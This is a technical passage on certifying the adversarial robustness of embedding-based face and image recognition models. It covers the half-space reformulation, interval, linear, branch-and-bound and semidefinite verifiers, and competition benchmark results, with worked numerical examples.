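The gallery is a weight matrix with one row for each anchor. Enrolling employees builds this matrix, which replaces the last layer that ArcFace discards. Each new hire adds a row, and therefore a new half-space condition that the verifier has to check before an old certificate holds again.

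People noticed the resemblance before anyone used it for verification. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017) uses it to extend a trained classifier to new classes by inserting the embeddings of a few examples as weights. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) similarly uses text embeddings in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space so an image can be matched to the closest of several written class names. The paper describes this matching as a linear classifier with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no bias, and the text half of CLIP as a network that generates the weights.

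*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses the cancellation of ‖z‖ in formal proofs. It checks statements such as "whenever this classifier predicts a truck, the image is closer to the concept of wheels than to the concept of wings", where closeness is cosine similarity to the directions that CLIP assigns to the concepts. Without ‖z‖, the constraints are linear, and a standard solver checked each statement within seconds. This was easier than certifying a perturbation ball because the paper used boxes of embeddings instead of sets of images, so the solver didn't have to model the network's earlier layers.

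After cancelling ‖z‖, the paper also introduces a measure of how badly a statement can fail. This measure grows with the length of z, so a large violation may reflect a long vector rather than a large difference in similarity. This does not affect whether a violation exists.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)

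For the input x = (2, 1), this gives z = (3, 1). Let the closest anchor be o = (1, 0) and its rival õ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1.

Using distances, the model first divides z by √10, which gives z̄ ≈ (0.949, 0.316). The squared distances are 0.103 to o and 0.356 to õ, so o is closer. The half-space test gets there faster. The difference between the anchors is (0.4, −0.8), and

(o − õ)·z = 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4

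which is positive.

How far can an attacker change x before the label flips? Near this input, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are positive, so the ReLU units pass them on unchanged. Substituting them for z gives

(o − õ)·z = 0.4(x₁ + x₂) − 0.8(x₁ − x₂) = −0.4x₁ + 1.2x₂

To lower this value, the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With an ℓ∞ radius of ε, the worst case is x = (2 + ε, 1 − ε), where the value is 0.4 − 1.6ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.25:

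| ε | Worst input | z | Squared distance to o | Squared distance to õ | (o − õ)·z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.103 | 0.356 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | (2.2, 0.8) | (3, 1.4) | 0.188 | 0.236 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | (2.25, 0.75) | (3, 1.5) | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 |
| 0.3 | (2.3, 0.7) | (3, 1.6) | 0.235 | 0.188 | −0.08 |

Every ball of radius below 0.25 is safe, and every ball of radius above 0.25 contains an adversarial example. This threshold is exact because both ReLU units stay positive throughout the ball of radius 0.25, so the network is linear there. The network is not linear everywhere, however. At x = (−1, 0), for instance, both sums are −1, so the ReLU units output zeros and z has no direction to compare with an anchor.

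### When the anchors have different lengths

The derivation used the length of z̄ only in a term that cancelled anyway. What it really needs is for the anchors to be equally long. If they are not, the terms ‖õ‖² − ‖o‖² stay in the formula, and multiplying by ‖z‖/2 gives

(o − õ)·z + ½(‖õ‖² − ‖o‖²)‖z‖ > 0

The new term contains ‖z‖, which is not linear in z. The region is still a cone, but its boundary is now curved.

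This happens when a system averages several embeddings to make an anchor without rescaling the result to length 1. The average of different unit vectors always has a length less than 1. Kim and colleagues rescale theirs, but *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) defines the anchor of a class as the plain average of its normalised embeddings.

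Whether this causes trouble depends on the rest of the system. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) also use plain averages, but they don't normalise the input's embedding either, so their rule is linear in z, with weights 2c and bias −‖c‖² for an average c. They found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine similarity for learning new classes from a few examples, so skipping the normalisation can be a sensible choice. The plain half-space test also applies to another version of their model, in which the anchors have length 1 and the input's embedding can have any length.

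Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, average the embeddings of several text descriptions of each class and compare images with the averages by dot product. This is linear whatever the lengths. (They describe the dot product as equivalent to cosine similarity, which would require rescaling the averages, and their formula does not do so.)

For anchors c₁ and c₂ of any length, the test for c₁ comes out as follows:

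| Input embedding | Comparison | Test | Linear in z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Cosine similarity | (c₁/‖c₁‖ − c₂/‖c₂‖)·z > 0 | Yes |
| Normalised | Dot product | (c₁ − c₂)·z > 0 | Yes |
| Not normalised | Distance | (c₁ − c₂)·z + ½(‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²) > 0 | Yes, with a bias |
| Normalised | Distance | (c₁ − c₂)·z + ½(‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²)‖z‖ > 0 | No |

These rules can give different matches for the same photo. Suppose Ana's anchor is the average of (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), which is (0.4, 0.8) and has a length of 0.89, while Ben's is still (1, 0). If we measure a normalised embedding's angle from Ben's anchor, Ana's region starts at 31.7 degrees by cosine similarity, 31.1 degrees by distance and 36.9 degrees by dot product. The first two rules match a photo at 34 degrees to Ana, but the dot product matches it to Ben, so a proof has to use the same rule as the deployed system.

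If the system compares distances to anchors of unequal length, the simplest remedy is to rescale them to the same length at enrolment, which restores the half-space test but slightly changes the decisions. Without rescaling, a verifier can ignore the extra term when the right anchor is shorter than its rival, because the term is then positive and (o − õ)·z > 0 is enough to guarantee the label. When the right anchor is longer, the term is negative, and the verifier needs an upper bound on ‖z‖ over the ball.

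### Several anchors per person

Real galleries often hold more than one photo of each person, and in the R@1 experiments every item in the reference set is an anchor. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) describes another design with several anchors per class, which clusters the examples of each class and uses the cluster centres as anchors.

Let Ana's anchors be a₁, a₂ and so on, and everyone else's b₁, b₂ and so on, all of length 1. The model identifies the photo as Ana if

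maxᵢ aᵢ·z > maxⱼ bⱼ·z

This is a comparison of two maxima, and Ana's region is now a union of cones, one for each of her anchors. To certify a ball exactly, a verifier has to show for every rival anchor bⱼ that

minimum over the ball of [maxᵢ (aᵢ − bⱼ)·z] > 0

The maximum sits inside the minimum, because a different anchor of Ana's may do the job at different points of the ball. A simpler condition picks one of Ana's anchors for each rival and sticks with it:

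for every j there is an i such that: minimum over the ball of (aᵢ − bⱼ)·z > 0

Each of these minimisations has the same form as before. The condition is sufficient, since one anchor that is closer than bⱼ everywhere is enough for Ana, but it is not necessary.

The simpler condition can fail even when the label is safe. For example, Ana might have the anchors (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), perhaps from photos of her left and right profile, and Ben the anchor (0, 0.8, 0.6). If an attacker can move z anywhere between (−0.5, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1), Ben's product with z is always 0.6. Ana's larger product is never below 0.8, so the label is safe. But the product for each of her anchors drops to 0.5 at one end of the range, so neither anchor beats Ben's throughout, and the simpler condition fails.

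Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, study both conditions for classifiers that compare an input with stored examples without first passing it through a network. With Euclidean distance, they can compute the exact certified radius in polynomial time. They also found that the bound from fixed pairs of anchors was often exact, in which case they didn't need to solve the harder problem. With a network between x and z, neither minimisation is easy, but the simpler condition has the form that classifier verifiers can handle.

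### How far away is the plane?

Some certificates start from the distance between an embedding and the boundary, and combine it with a limit on how far a change to the input can move the embedding. Let g be a point in the embedding space, c₁ the anchor closest to it and c₂ a rival. All three can have any length. The function

h(p) = ‖p − c₂‖² − ‖p − c₁‖² = 2(c₁ − c₂)·p + ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²

is positive where c₁ is closer and zero on the plane midway between the anchors. The shortest way from g to this plane is at right angles to it, in the direction of c₂ − c₁. A step of length t in that direction lowers h by 2t‖c₁ − c₂‖, so h reaches zero after a distance of

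t = (‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

If g = c₁, the formula gives ‖c₁ − c₂‖/2, half the distance between the anchors, as expected.

Pautov and colleagues derive the same distance for their certificates, but their theorem and algorithm both have ‖c₁ − c₂‖² in the denominator. The square is a mistake, since the preceding lines of their proof lead to the first power, which Voráček and Hein also have. With the square, the distance from c₁ to the plane would always be 0.5, no matter how close c₂ is. The printed formula overstates the distance whenever the two anchors are less than 1 apart, which for unit vectors means an angle below 60 degrees. If their code follows the printed algorithm, some of the certified radii they report may be too large.

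Their method also considers only the two anchors closest to g, but the nearest plane may be the one between c₁ and a more distant rival. For example, suppose g is at 0 degrees on a unit circle, c₁ is at 10 degrees, and two rivals are at 12 and −13 degrees. The rival at 12 degrees is closer to g, but the plane between it and c₁ is at 11 degrees, a distance of 0.19 from g. The plane between the other rival and c₁ is at −1.5 degrees, a distance of 0.03. A certificate has to use the smallest distance over all rivals, as Voráček and Hein do.

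For a normalised embedding, the formula gives a slightly conservative distance, because the closest point on the plane is not on the sphere. In the small network above, z̄ is 0.1414 from the plane, but the nearest point where the plane meets the circle is 0.1418 away.

Voráček and Hein also give the distance in other norms. For ℓ∞, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c₁ − c₂ replaces its length in the denominator. The same rule works for any plane, including the small network's boundary in input space, −0.4x₁ + 1.2x₂ = 0. At x = (2, 1), the left side is 0.4 and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1.6, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, as in the table. The ℓ₂ distance is 0.4/√1.6, or about 0.32. This works because the small network is linear around x. In a larger network, many ReLU units switch on or off within the ball, so a boundary that is flat in the space of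 z has many bends in the space of images.

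## What can existing classifier verifiers do with the half-space test?

To a verifier, the half-space test looks like the margin between two classes, so any method that can bound a classifier's margins can bound this too. For each rival anchor õ, the verifier needs

minimum of (o − õ)·z, over all x in B(x₀, ε)

or a lower bound on it. If the result is positive for every rival, the label is certified. The methods differ in how close their bound comes to the true minimum and in how long they take. All the published measurements below come from classifiers, because the half-space form has so far been a result on paper.

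### Preparing the network

To verify a metric learning model with an existing tool, an operator first has to delete the network's normalisation step and add a bias-free linear layer with one row, o − õ, for each rival. With 1,000 people and 512-dimensional embeddings, the layer's weights form a 999 × 512 matrix. The tool then has to prove that all 999 outputs stay positive.

Most tools accept VNN-LIB, a common file format that an annual competition has helped to establish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of inequalities that must all hold. With one anchor per person, each alternative is a single inequality, (o − õ)·z ≤ 0.

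The format also covers people with several anchors. Ana loses the match if some rival anchor bⱼ is at least as close as every one of hers, meaning (aᵢ − bⱼ)·z ≤ 0 for all i. Each rival anchor gives one alternative, which contains one inequality for each of Ana's anchors. A tool that supports the full format can work on this exact condition without picking one of Ana's anchors in advance.

If the tool finds a counterexample, the operator can run it through the original model, normalisation included, and see whether the name really changes.

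### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. In the small network from before, z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), the input is x = (2, 1) and the anchors are o = (1, 0) and õ = (0.6, 0.8). With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, x₁ lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. So z₁ lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and z₂ between 0.8 and 1.2.

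Suppose the verifier keeps the normalisation. The length of z is then between 2.91 and 3.42, and dividing one interval by the other gives

z̄₁ between 0.819 and 1.099, z̄₂ between 0.234 and 0.412

The lower bound on (o − õ)·z̄ is 0.4 × 0.819 − 0.8 × 0.412 ≈ −0.002, so the verifier can't certify the ball. It fails because of how the method bounds the division. The method gets 0.819 by dividing the smallest z₁ by the largest length, although z only reaches that length when z₁ is at its largest. It also allows z̄₁ to be as large as 1.099, but no entry of a unit vector can exceed 1.

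Without the normalisation, the same intervals give

0.4 × 2.8 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.16

and the ball is certified. Someone could also write a special rule for normalisation that avoids impossible combinations, and in two dimensions it would work just as well. The half-space test makes that effort unnecessary.

For a general radius ε, the interval bound on the half-space test is 0.4 − 2.4ε, which is positive up to ε = 1/6. With the crude division, the method certifies only up to about 0.098. The exact limit is 0.25, so even the better version fails to certify a third of the safe range. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest z₁, which requires a small x₁, with the largest z₂, which requires a large x₁. In a deep network, this kind of error occurs in every layer, so the intervals usually soon become too wide to be useful unless training has kept them narrow.

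### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation stores z₁ as an expression in x instead of an interval, which preserves its dependence on the input. Both ReLU units in the example stay positive, so the expressions are exact. The method gets the same minimum as the hand calculation, 0.4 − 1.6ε, and certifies every radius below 0.25.

The method becomes approximate when a ReLU unit might be on or off. To see this, move the same network to the input x = (1, 1), where z = (2, 0), and use the anchors o = (0.8, 0.6) and õ = (0, 1). The test is now

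0.8z₁ − 0.4z₂ > 0

and its value at the unchanged input is 1.6. Let ε be 0.9, which is enormous for such an input but keeps the arithmetic simple. The first unit stays positive. The second receives y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which can be anything from −1.8 to 1.8.

A linear method replaces the bend in the ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Here the line is z₂ ≤ 0.5y₂ + 0.9. Substituting it gives a lower bound of

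0.6x₁ + x₂ − 0.36

whose minimum is −0.2, at x = (0.1, 0.1). But at that point y₂ is 0, so the real z₂ is 0 as well, and the real value of the test is 0.16. The line allowed z₂ to be 0.9.

When z₂ has a positive coefficient, the method needs a line below the ReLU instead, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slope by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

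### Splitting into cases

An exact method can remove the error by treating the two states of the unit separately. If y₂ ≥ 0, then z₂ = y₂ and the test is 0.4x₁ + 1.2x₂, which is at least 0.16. If y₂ ≤ 0, then z₂ = 0 and the test is 0.8(x₁ + x₂), which is also at least 0.16. The test is positive in both cases, so the method certifies the ball.

This is branch and bound. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so a practical tool calculates a quick bound for each case and splits only those it can't yet certify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how α,β-CROWN builds the splits into its linear bounds and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver.

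A mixed-integer solver accepts linear inequalities and variables that must be whole numbers. If a unit's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the following constraints describe its output z exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the robustness of a whole classifier this way in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*. Using the program for a metric learning model only requires replacing the class scores with products of z and the anchors.

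### Semidefinite relaxation

Wang and colleagues describe the ReLU with products instead of whole numbers. For a unit with input y and output z, they require

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) ≤ 0

The first two conditions make both factors of the product non-negative. The product therefore has to be exactly zero, so z is either 0 or y. For a network with one hidden layer, weights W and biases b, the search for an adversarial example becomes a quadratic program:

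minimise (o − õ)·z

subject to zᵢ ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ yᵢ, zᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0 for every hidden unit i

y = Wx + b

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Deeper networks need more variables of the same kind. The program is exact, so it is as hard to solve as the original problem.

Wang and colleagues use Shor's relaxation to make the program easier to solve. Let v be the list containing the number 1 followed by all the entries of z and x. The matrix V = v vᵀ then contains the product of every pair of entries in v. Every expression in the program, including zᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ), is a weighted sum of entries of V, so the objective and constraints are linear in V. The remaining difficulty is that V must come from a single list v, which means that V has rank 1. Shor's relaxation drops the rank-1 condition and keeps two weaker ones: the top-left entry of V is 1, and V is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀVw ≥ 0 for every vector w.

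In effect, the attacker may now use a mixture of several inputs, and the constraints only have to hold on average over the mixture. A single input is still allowed, so the minimum can fall but cannot rise, and a positive minimum is a valid certificate. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

Applied to the example with ε = 0.9, the semidefinite relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.11. It certifies the ball without splitting any cases:

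| Method | Lower bound at ε = 0.9 | Certifies radii up to |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.56 | 0.67 |
| Linear bounds | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Branch and bound | 0.16 (exact) | 1 |

### The 2023 experiment

Wang and colleagues used this relaxation to build a tool called ShenBao and compared it with BCP, an earlier tool that combines intervals with a limit on how far the network can stretch distances. They used 200 test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and one with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Different versions of the networks had ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, or training that tightens BCP's own bounds.

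Some of the results, as numbers of images out of 200:

| Network and training | ℓ₂ radius | Still correct under attack | Certified by ShenBao | Certified by BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary | 0.5 | 138 | 70 | 5 |
| Smaller, for BCP | 0.5 | 190 | 177 | 176 |
| Smaller, PGD | 0.5 | 191 | 178 | 72 |
| Larger, for BCP | 0.7 | 182 | 151 | 158 |
| Larger, PGD | 0.7 | 195 | 177 | 0 |
| Larger, PGD | 1.3 | 167 | 90 | 0 |

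On the larger PGD-trained network, BCP certified no images at any of the three radii, while ShenBao certified 177 at the smallest. Someone who used only BCP might have concluded that PGD training gives no provable robustness.

Wang and colleagues report that ShenBao was 60% more precise than BCP on average, but its advantage came from networks that weren't trained for BCP. In the nine tests on those networks, ShenBao certified 1,157 images in total and BCP certified 306. BCP did slightly better in the six tests on networks trained for it, with 913 images to ShenBao's 896. A tight relaxation is therefore most valuable when the network wasn't trained for a particular verifier, as is the case for nearly every metric learning model in use.

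ShenBao is much slower than BCP. It took an average of 102 seconds to solve one semidefinite program for the smaller network and 426 seconds for the larger one. Each image needs nine programs, one for each wrong digit, so running them one after another takes about 15 minutes per image for the smaller network and 64 minutes for the larger one. BCP needed about two seconds for all 200 images. The comparison is a little unfair to ShenBao, because its general-purpose solver ran on ordinary processors while BCP ran on graphics processors, but better hardware would not close a gap this large.

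Much of the computation comes from the size of the matrix V. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 64 hidden units V has 849 rows and about 361,000 distinct entries. For a 112 × 112 face crop, the pixels alone would account for more than 700 million distinct entries.

Both networks in the experiment were digit classifiers. Wang and colleagues derived the quadratic program for metric learning models, but they did not test it on one.

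### Would other verifiers struggle?

Wang and colleagues present metric learning as an example of what their approach can handle and others may not. The interval calculation above supports this claim only for the original formula, where propagating intervals through the division lost an obtainable certificate.

But Wang and colleagues' own derivation removes the difficulty regardless of the verifier used. Cancelling ‖z‖ takes a few lines of school algebra, with no quadratic constraints or semidefinite matrices. After that, the problem is as easy or hard for intervals, linear bounds and mixed-integer solvers as verifying any classifier of the same size. Wang and colleagues accept this in their discussion, writing that one can then choose techniques from ordinary feed-forward models. Their contribution to metric learning is the reformulation, which is just as useful with verifiers that don't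 rely on semidefinite programming.

Quadratic constraints have an advantage when the length of z does not cancel, as with anchors of different lengths. A new variable n with n ≥ 0 and n² = ‖z‖² describes that length exactly, so the problem remains a quadratic program. It is unknown how tight the relaxation would then be.

### A thousand anchors

For a digit classifier, there are nine wrong answers to rule out per image, but for a face recogniser covering a company's 1,000 employees, there are 999 per photo. Solving one semidefinite program per wrong answer, one after another, would take about 28 hours per photo at 102 seconds each, or nearly five days at 426 seconds. Those times are for networks far smaller than any face recogniser. The programs are independent, so they could run in parallel, but the total computation would stay the same.

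Most of this work is repetition. All 999 programs describe the same network and the same ball, and differ only in the vector o − õ. A method that bounds z directly can do the expensive part once. Suppose it has found that each zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Put the vectors o − õ into a matrix D with one row per rival, and split it into D₊, which keeps the positive entries, and D₋, which keeps the negative ones. The lower bounds for all the rivals are then the entries of

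D₊ l + D₋ u

For 999 rivals and 512-dimensional embeddings, this takes about half a million multiplications. Checking an existing certificate against a new hire requires one more row but doesn't require going through the network again.

However, separate intervals for the entries of z ignore how those entries move together. In the small network, this lowered the certified limit from 0.25 to 1/6. Storing linear expressions in x preserves more of the connection. Combining such expressions for a 112 × 112 face crop and 999 rivals takes about 19 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Tracing each row of D back through the network separately gives even tighter bounds, and the rivals can still share the bounds on the hidden layers.

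Branch and bound is harder to share, because the splits that help against Ben may be useless against Cem. The obvious solution is to use it only for the rivals that need it. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested the same idea on whole images. They ran a cheap linear verifier first and a semidefinite one only on the images that the first could not certify. On an MNIST network, this reduced the running time from 156 minutes to 72 and raised the certified share from 22% to 36%. They describe the semidefinite verifier as the tighter of the two, but explain that its solver often failed to converge, so it missed images it should have been able to certify.

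The same cascade could run over the rivals in a gallery. If the matrix product clears all but ten of them, the semidefinite programs for the smaller network take 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. It also makes sense to start with the rivals whose planes are closest to the photo's embedding, because one adversarial example rules out a certificate.

Mixed-integer solvers offer two other ways to save work. The program that Bosman and colleagues use includes the maximum over all wrong classes, so one run covers every rival, but this adds a 999-way choice to those for the ReLU units. They also tried reusing the solver's earlier work, such as its tree of cases, on similar problems. This reduced the running time in most cases and solved some problems that had timed out when started from scratch. They changed the radius, the image and the network, but not the target of the attack. The method should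 work well for replacing one rival anchor with another, because the possible values of z stay the same. However, they used an open-source solver that they do not consider state of the art, so their savings may not carry over to the best tools.

### How large a network?

The competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can handle. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, running on rented machines with at most one GPU each. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and Vibecheck finished close behind. Vibecheck is a new tool, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. In both years, the strongest tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound.

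These are some of the image benchmarks, with the best result among the tools that ranked first and second:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

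"Solved" includes finding a counterexample. Of the 160 solved problems for CIFAR-100, 127 were proofs.

The first row is less impressive than it looks because, although VGG16 is a full-sized image classifier, some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet rows are more informative, but they do not show what share of ordinary photos a verifier would certify. The organisers of those benchmarks made the competition harder by removing the images that a basic linear method could certify.

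This filtering shows how much the computationally heavier techniques add. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, tries PGD and then linear bounds, without splitting. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 problems, one fewer than the winner. On CIFAR-100, it found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but produced no proofs.

Results for six classifiers trained to be easy to certify are a better guide to everyday performance. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of clean images correctly and was certified correct on 66.0%. A wider version was more accurate on clean images, at 85.4%, but only 60.3% were certified, and 14.3% ran out of time. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the narrower network reached 41.2% clean accuracy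 and 27.8% certified accuracy. So even with small radii and training designed to help, certification takes a lot of computing time, and the networks that are easiest to certify are not very accurate.

Input size matters too. A 112 × 112 face crop has exactly four times as many values as the TinyImageNet images in the competition.

Normalisation inside a network is still difficult for verifiers, because the half-space test can't remove it there. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the current input, much as an embedding is divided by its own length. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and use batch normalisation, which is linear because it divides by constants fixed after training. A verifier for place recognition models built on DINOv2, like the ones Kira and colleagues attacked, would have to handle many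 standard transformer layers before it reached the anchors.

Support for nonlinear operations is growing, however. α,β-CROWN can bound and split on functions such as the sigmoid, sine and cosine, and it solved 68 of 69 problems on a benchmark of power-grid models that includes these functions. In 2026, the competition also adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of its format that allows nonlinear properties and several runs of the same network. If an attacker can change both photos in one-to-one matching, as in the kind of attack that defeated MarkMatch, the property needs two runs and a product of their outputs. The new format can express this property, but it may still be hard to prove.

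Verifiers also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results and α,β-CROWN had one, in a count that includes missing counterexamples. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, although it came tenth overall and the winner reported only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with an adversarial example, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT may still have an excellent method for transformers. Rounding is another problem, since many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a deployed network uses approximate ones. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked separately.

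### The closest anyone has come

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a metric learning model, but one of them, safeNLP, involves embeddings. Its designers embedded different wordings of the same sentence with Sentence-BERT, a language model, and drew a 30-dimensional box around the results. The tools then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, so a new wording of the sentence could still have an embedding outside the box.

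*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* comes closer. One of its experiments tests CLIP itself as the classifier, with the average text embedding of each class as an anchor. But like the paper's other checks, it starts from regions of embeddings and leaves out the network that turns pixels into embeddings.

A full test would take a ball of images as input and compare their embeddings with the anchors. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks would be convenient for this, since replacing the last layer with a gallery of 100 anchors would leave the rest of the network, and most of the verifier's computation, unchanged. But the result might make metric learning models look easier to certify than they usually are, because those networks were trained in a way that suits linear bounds. An ordinary embedding model would probably be much harder to certify, as the ordinarily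 trained digit classifier was with BCP.

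## Does the equivalence survive when a match is decided by a threshold?

Not unchanged. The nearest-anchor rule compares two similarities that both contain the same division by ‖z‖, so the division cancels. The threshold rule compares one similarity with a fixed number τ, and nothing on the other side cancels it. The system accepts a match if

o·z̄ ≥ τ

and multiplying both sides by ‖z‖ gives

o·z ≥ τ‖z‖

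With a threshold, the length of z no longer cancels out, and it is not linear in z. Wang and colleagues cover only the nearest-anchor rule, so the conditions and worked examples below are derived here, not taken from published work, unless a source is named.

The new condition holds when the angle between z and o is at most arccos τ, so the accepted region is a round cone with o as its axis. At τ = 0 the cone is a half-space, and at τ = 0.9 it extends only 25.8 degrees from the axis. Changing the length of z still doesn't affect the decision, but the boundary is now curved.

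### Which number is the threshold?

Squared distance on the unit sphere equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so a cut-off t on squared distance corresponds to a cosine cut-off of τ = 1 − t/2. A cut-off d on plain distance corresponds to τ = 1 − d²/2.

Mixing up the two formulas changes which system a proof covers. *How Far is Too Far?* (Viotto, Samonek and colleagues, 2026) reports unsquared distances. For LFW, a standard set of face photos, its threshold from labelled pairs averages 1.20, which means τ = 0.28 and an angle of about 74 degrees. Someone who took 1.20 for a squared distance would get τ = 0.40 and verify a stricter system than the real one. *Face Recognition* (2020) writes the matching rule as "distance at most θ" but measures closeness by cosine similarity, which requires the opposite inequality.

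The threshold can also change while the network stays the same. Viotto and colleagues propose setting it without labels, at the lowest point between the two peaks in a histogram of distances. On handwritten digits this gives a threshold of 0.43, while using labelled pairs gives 1.14. Both classify 99% of pairs correctly, but the cone reaches 25 degrees from its axis with the first threshold and 70 degrees with the second. One version of their method recalculates the threshold after every 64 comparisons, which could make a certificate obsolete within minutes.

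An operator can avoid some of this by recording the most demanding τ for which a proof succeeds. A proof that a match stays accepted at τ = 0.5 also holds at every lower threshold, and a proof that one stays rejected at 0.5 also holds at every higher threshold.

### The small network with a threshold

In the earlier example, the input (2, 1) gave z = (3, 1), with the closest anchor at o = (1, 0) and its rival at õ = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between z and o is 3/√10 ≈ 0.949, so with τ = 0.9 the system accepts the match.

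The attacker's best move is the same as before, x = (2 + ε, 1 − ε), which gives z = (3, 1 + 2ε). The match holds as long as

3 ≥ 0.9 √(9 + (1 + 2ε)²)

and solving for ε gives a limit of about 0.226:

| ε | z | Cosine with o | Cosine with õ | Nearest anchor | Match with o accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 0.949 | 0.822 | o | Yes |
| 0.2 | (3, 1.4) | 0.906 | 0.882 | o | Yes |
| 0.24 | (3, 1.48) | 0.897 | 0.892 | o | No |
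| 0.25 | (3, 1.5) | 0.894 | 0.894 | Tie | No |

The nearest-anchor certificate is still correct between 0.226 and 0.25, but the door stays shut. If τ were 0.85, the nearest anchor would change first. A system that uses both rules keeps its decision only up to the smaller of the two limits.

One proof covers both rules when the cone's angle is less than half the angle between o and every rival, because any embedding inside the cone is then closest to o. This condition holds in the example, where the cone's angle is 25.8 degrees and half the angle between the anchors is 26.6 degrees. At the LFW threshold, every rival would have to be more than 147 degrees away from o, which is unrealistic for a gallery of any size.

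### Proving that an impostor stays out

Define

g(z) = o·z − τ‖z‖

so that the system accepts when g(z) ≥ 0. For τ above 0, g is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards like a hill. All the thresholds that Viotto and colleagues report for normalised embeddings correspond to a positive τ.

To prove that an impostor stays rejected, a verifier has to show that the maximum of g over the ball is negative. Because g is concave in z, any local maximum over a convex set of z values is also the global maximum. The network makes the set of reachable z values complicated, but once a relaxation replaces this set with a larger convex one, the whole problem is convex and standard solvers can handle it efficiently.

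A verifier for ordinary classifiers can even do it with a half-space test. For any vector u of length 1, ‖z‖ is at least u·z, so

g(z) ≤ (o − τu)·z

If the right side is negative throughout the ball, g is negative there too. The last layer then needs one row, o − τu, in place of the nearest-anchor rule's o − õ. A natural choice for u is the direction of the unchanged photo's embedding, because the two sides are then equal at that photo.

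Suppose the person in the example claims to be the owner of õ. The cosine is 0.822, so the system rejects the claim at τ = 0.9. The rejection holds up to an exact limit of ε ≈ 0.274, but the half-space test with u = z̄ certifies it only up to 0.239. Tilting u to (0.889, 0.458) lets the test certify up to the exact limit. A suitable u always exists when the set of reachable values is convex and does not intersect the cone, because a plane then separates them. The equivalence with classifiers therefore holds for rejection, but using it requires searching for u.

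To be rejected, a person who isn't in the gallery must score below the threshold for every anchor, so a gallery of 1,000 anchors requires 1,000 tests. If all the tests use the same u, their 1,000 rows fit into a single last layer and share the bounds on the rest of the network.

### Proving that the owner gets in

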